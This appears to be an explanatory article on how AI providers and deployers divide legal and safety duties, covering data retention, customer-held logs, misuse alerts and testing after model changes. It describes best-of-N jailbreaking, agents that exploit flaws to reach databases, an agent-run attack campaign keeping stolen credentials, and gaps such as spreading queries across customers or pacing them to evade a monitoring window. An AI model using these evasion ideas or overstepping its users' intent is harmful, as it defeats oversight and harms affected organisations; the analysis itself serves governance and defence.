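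The airline must also indemnify Anthropic. If a passenger uses the assistant in breach of Anthropic's usage policy and someone sues Anthropic over it, the airline generally has to pay for the defence and any judgment. Except for indemnities, the terms cap each company's liability at the fees paid in the previous 12 months. An airline that pays $200,000 a year for Claude could therefore recover at most $200,000 if the service failed, and only if it could prove a valid claim, while its own liability for passengers' misuse would be uncapped.

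OpenAI's business terms divided responsibility in much the same way in 2025. Customers had to evaluate the outputs, and OpenAI's indemnity covered intellectual property claims.

Usage policies add conditions for sensitive uses. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review advice or decisions in fields such as law, healthcare, insurance and employment before they reached consumers. It also required the deployer to disclose its use of AI. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 banned automating high-stakes decisions without human review in a similar list of areas. An airline using OpenAI's models to rank job applicants would therefore have had to find human reviewers two years before the EU's oversight duty for such systems takes effect.

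### Six duties and what the provider contributes

A provider can support *human oversight* with software that pauses an agent until someone approves an action, but the airline has to decide who may overrule a ranking of job applicants, train those people and give them enough time.

Providers monitor mainly for misuse, such as cyberattacks. The deployer of a recruitment system has to watch for other problems, such as the system starting to rank older applicants lower. Detecting this requires comparing many rankings with the applicants' ages, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitoring is not designed to do.

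The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, and a provider's logs don't last that long. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives the same period for its most capable models, and by default Anthropic keeps no conversation content for the others.

An alert from the provider can start an investigation, but the deployer has to establish what happened and decide whether to report an incident. OpenAI makes customers who opt out of its content logs responsible for "any moderation and reporting requirements under applicable law".

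Provider safeguards do little for *accuracy*, because a false statement about baggage fees doesn't violate their usage policies. They do more for *confidentiality*, since both companies encrypt stored business data and don't train on it without permission. Both also offer eligible customers *zero data retention*, which means the provider discards prompts and responses after answering.

A developer with zero data retention can lose that protection by accident. Newer versions of Anthropic's web search tool filter results by running code, and Anthropic can keep data from code execution for up to 30 days. To avoid this, the developer has to turn the filtering off, because Anthropic's system won't necessarily reject a request that uses it. Under its separate arrangement for US health records, Anthropic does block most features that the arrangement doesn't cover.

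| Duty | What the provider can contribute | What the deployer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Approval tools and information about the model's limits | Choose, train and support reviewers who can intervene |
| Monitoring | Detection of misuse and of some agents that depart from instructions | Check how the system treats the people it affects |
| Logs | Short-term records and request numbers | Keep its own record for as long as the law requires |
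| Incident reports | Alerts with a category of concern | Investigate, assess the harm and notify the right parties |
| Accuracy | Test results for the model and, on some platforms, grounding checks | Test the application, maintain its sources and correct errors |
| Confidentiality | Encryption and limits on storage, training and staff access | Control access, choose suitable features and protect its own logs |

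### Why Anthropic began keeping conversations

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it stopped offering ordinary zero data retention for its most capable models and began keeping conversations with them for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, for example, an attacker tries hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one gets past the safeguards. A filter that examines each request separately can't detect the repetition.

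Under the 30-day policy, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can get access, for example when an automated system flags a conversation, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has flagged the content or the law requires longer storage. It may keep flagged conversations for up to two years.

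Many regulated companies couldn't accept Anthropic storing their data for 30 days. They had to notify their own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal storage rules before adding Anthropic as a company that stores their data, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Some also work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, so they needed any human reviewer to be one of their own staff. Help Net Security also points out that Anthropic argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" without showing why that should be 30 days.

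Anthropic predicted in an August risk report, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, that retention "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and might harm its business, especially if competitors did not do the same. On August 19, OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer zero data retention for its most advanced models. On September 1, Anthropic announced a replacement, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), for regulated customers.

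### Who holds the data, the keys and the alerts

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer stores the conversations and Anthropic's software looks for misuse. For the airline, it would work like this:

1. The agent sends a request to Claude and receives a reply.
2. A record of the exchange goes into the airline's own cloud account, encrypted with the airline's key.
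3. Automated systems analyse a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological threats, or the use of stolen credentials.
4. If they find a worrying pattern, they create an alert called a Safety Case.
5. The airline's security staff retrieve the alert and investigate.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses. The monitoring can also detect agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database.

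OpenAI's Private Safety Processing has a version for customers with zero data retention, in which conversations stay in storage the customer controls. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the customer. If the customer wants to appeal, it can choose to share the relevant conversations. In another version, called Private Retention, OpenAI stores the conversations itself.

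| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | Who controls the keys | Who reviews an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30-day retention, bought directly | Anthropic's systems | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer supplies its own key | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic, EFS with all its options | The customer's cloud account | The customer | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | The customer | The customer's staff; OpenAI gets the category and severity |
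| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI's systems | The customer, according to the August announcement | The customer's staff; OpenAI's staff can't read the content unless the law requires it |

Images that may show child sexual abuse are a likely reason for exceptions in both companies' systems. OpenAI says it keeps such images for manual review even under zero data retention.

EFS customers have to choose the storage, the encryption key and fully automated review separately. An airline that turned on only the storage option might still have its data reviewed by people at Anthropic. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's own Claude service, the cloud company operates the safeguards and processes the data, so the airline would have to read that company's terms too. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud company charges for storage and data transfers.

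"Zero data retention" is a slightly misleading name for these arrangements, because the customer has to keep the data so that the provider can monitor it. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask whether the promise also covers metadata and safety signals. They should also ask about flagged content. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copies after moving the data to the customer's storage, but Anthropic's general rule lets it keep flagged conversations for up to two years even with zero data retention, and the documentation doesn't clearly exempt EFS from that rule.

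Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS entered public beta in late November. Eligible organisations can use it through Anthropic, Amazon or Google, and support for Microsoft's Foundry is planned. Anthropic promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 while they waited. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, the June policy still applies to subscribers that aren't enterprise customers, so a small company may not have the same choices as a bank.

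By late November, OpenAI's documentation listed both versions of Private Safety Processing, but customers need approval to use them. With advance written notice, OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for a particular model and move that customer to Private Retention. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead keep flagged conversations and have its own staff read them. A hospital that has promised patients that no outside company will store their data therefore needs a plan for such a notice.

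### Whether an alert adds to a deployer's duties

No court or regulator appears to have decided whether receiving these alerts gives a deployer new legal duties. Based on existing contracts and laws, an alert seems more likely to trigger a duty the deployer already has than to create a new one.

The clearest example is in Anthropic's terms, which require a customer to tell Anthropic promptly if it believes someone has compromised its account. A Safety Case about stolen credentials could easily give the airline reason to believe this.

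EU data protection law requires a company to notify the authorities within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Under European regulators' guidance, a company is aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, and it may carry out a short investigation first. An unconfirmed alert would therefore not usually start the 72 hours, but the airline should investigate it at once.

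Under the AI Act, a deployer of a high-risk system will have to suspend it if there is reason to think the system presents a risk. An alert that an agent is breaking into other systems could be such a reason. But most EFS alerts would have little to do with the risks of a recruitment system, because the monitoring doesn't check for unfair rankings.

In a negligence case, an ignored alert could be damaging evidence. If the airline left a warning about stolen credentials unread for three weeks while the thief copied passengers' records, it would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care. If its staff had checked the alert the same day and recorded why they thought it was a false alarm, it would have a much better defence, even if they were wrong. Refusing to receive alerts wouldn't necessarily protect the airline, since a claimant could argue that a careful company would have accepted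 free warnings.

Each alert therefore needs a reviewer, a deadline and a written reason for closing it. EFS provides none of these, and Help Net Security notes that the customer has to staff the alert queue. This adds little work for a bank with a security team on duty all night, but a ten-person software company may have nobody to read an alert that arrives on a Saturday.

### When the provider changes a tested system

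Fallbacks and classifier updates can make a deployer's test results outdated even if the deployer changes nothing. After the changes to Fable 5's classifiers in July and August, for example, an airline's tests from June no longer reflected the system it was running. Anthropic promises in its terms to give 30 days' notice of most changes to those terms, but not of changes to a classifier.

Adopting EFS can also change the application. Anthropic says that its options don't alter the model's behaviour, but some features stop working:

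- With a customer-managed key, the most capable models lose *structured outputs*, which force a response into a format the developer has specified. This apparently includes the strict format for tool calls. A gate that had always received a valid reservation number might start to receive malformed calls.
- The Batch API, which processes large sets of requests without immediate replies, refuses new jobs. An airline that used it for offline evaluation would have to send its test cases as ordinary requests.
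- Anthropic's hosted service for running agents doesn't run new sessions.

An airline should therefore turn on EFS in a test environment first and rerun its evaluation there.

To detect changes it hasn't been told about, the airline could send the same 300 acceptable requests through the application every day. If a new classifier wrongly blocked 1% of such requests, the chance of at least one block on the first day would be about 95%, assuming the requests were varied enough for the blocks to be independent. With a false-block rate of 0.1%, the chance would be only 26%. The requests should cover subjects that classifiers might mistake for something dangerous, such as passengers' medical letters.

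A small decline in quality is harder to detect than a block. Suppose the agent's success rate falls from 90% to 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the airline would need to grade about 700 independent conversations before the change and 700 after it. It should also compare the results separately for each model that answered, because a few conversations handled by a weaker fallback model could have little effect on the overall success rate.

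If only a classifier has changed, the airline can rerun only the acceptable requests and check what happens after a block. It needs to repeat the full evaluation when it switches to a new model or fallback model.

For high-risk systems, planning ahead could also reduce legal work. The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the provider foresaw in its original assessment. A company building a recruitment system could therefore test the main and fallback models from the start and document when the system may switch between them. It could also use the written agreement that the Act will require with its suppliers to ask for advance notice of relevant changes.

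### Why alerts are not an audit record

Suppose a passenger disputes a refund four months after the agent refused it. The airline needs to reconstruct that conversation but probably has no alert for it. If a monitor flags 20 of 100,000 conversations a day, it produces no alerts for the other 99,980.

Even for flagged conversations, the provider's records may have gaps. OpenAI warns that retrieving an alert can fail because the record is missing or incomplete, and that its alerts don't provide "a complete audit history". A Safety Case from Anthropic leaves out the text the airline would need to judge what the agent did.

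Anthropic also offers a Compliance API, which lets a customer's security team collect activity records. Its activity feed goes back six years but doesn't include prompts or responses from applications built on the Claude Platform. If the airline uses its own encryption key, its cloud provider records each time Anthropic uses that key, according to Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* These records help show when Anthropic's systems accessed data, but not why an agent refused a refund.

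The airline therefore has to build its own record of each decision. For the disputed refund, it would include:

- the passenger's messages, the agent's replies and any documents the agent retrieved;
- the name of the model that answered and the version of the system prompt;
- each proposed tool call, the gate's decision and the facts it used, and the result;
- the name of any employee who reviewed the case, with the time and the decision;
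- the provider's request number, so that staff can match a later alert to the conversation.

The conversations that EFS stores in the airline's cloud account could overlap with this record, but they wouldn't show why a gate blocked a call or what a human reviewer decided, unless the application had sent that information to Claude.

The airline also has to keep this record confidential, because it may contain passport numbers and medical letters. That duty lasts as long as the airline keeps the record, and zero data retention at the provider doesn't reduce it. The airline can store the most sensitive documents separately, restrict who can open them, and delete them once it has no legal reason to keep them.

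### Central detection and local judgement

The providers' argument for running safeguards centrally is strongest for attacks that no single customer could recognise. Pogorelec cites an Anthropic report from September on an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Providers also employ specialists in cyberattacks and biological threats, which few airlines do. If customers could turn the safeguards off, attackers would have good reason to steal the credentials of those that did.

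Deployers have a good argument for controlling data and review, because they carry most of the liability and know more about the work. A bank's security team can quickly confirm that a suspicious series of requests came from an authorised test of the bank's own systems, while an outside reviewer might have to suspend the account to be safe. The bank may also be legally unable to show the reviewer the documents that would settle the question.

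Commercial interests affect both sides of the dispute. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, and The Next Web reports that The Wall Street Journal saw OpenAI's announcement as an attempt to win over Anthropic customers unhappy with retention. More than 100 customers helped design EFS, but Help Net Security calls them a self-selected group of large buyers, so their approval is weak evidence of what smaller companies need.

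EFS and Private Safety Processing are sensible compromises because they leave detection with the provider and move storage and most of the review to the customer. But they may lose some of the advantage of central monitoring. Anthropic's announcement describes looking for patterns across sessions and accounts, but it doesn't make clear whether the software can combine data from different customers' storage. If it can't, an attacker who spreads twenty questions across twenty companies' assistants might escape notice.

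The length of the monitoring window matters too, and Anthropic hasn't published it. If it were 30 days, an attacker who asked one question every two days would never have more than about 15 questions in the window. A longer window would detect slower attacks but require customers to store more sensitive data.

Sending alerts to the customer also works badly if the customer is the one misusing the model. OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert, so it can act even if the customer does nothing. Anthropic can suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is breaking its rules, but its EFS announcement doesn't cover what happens when a customer ignores an alert.
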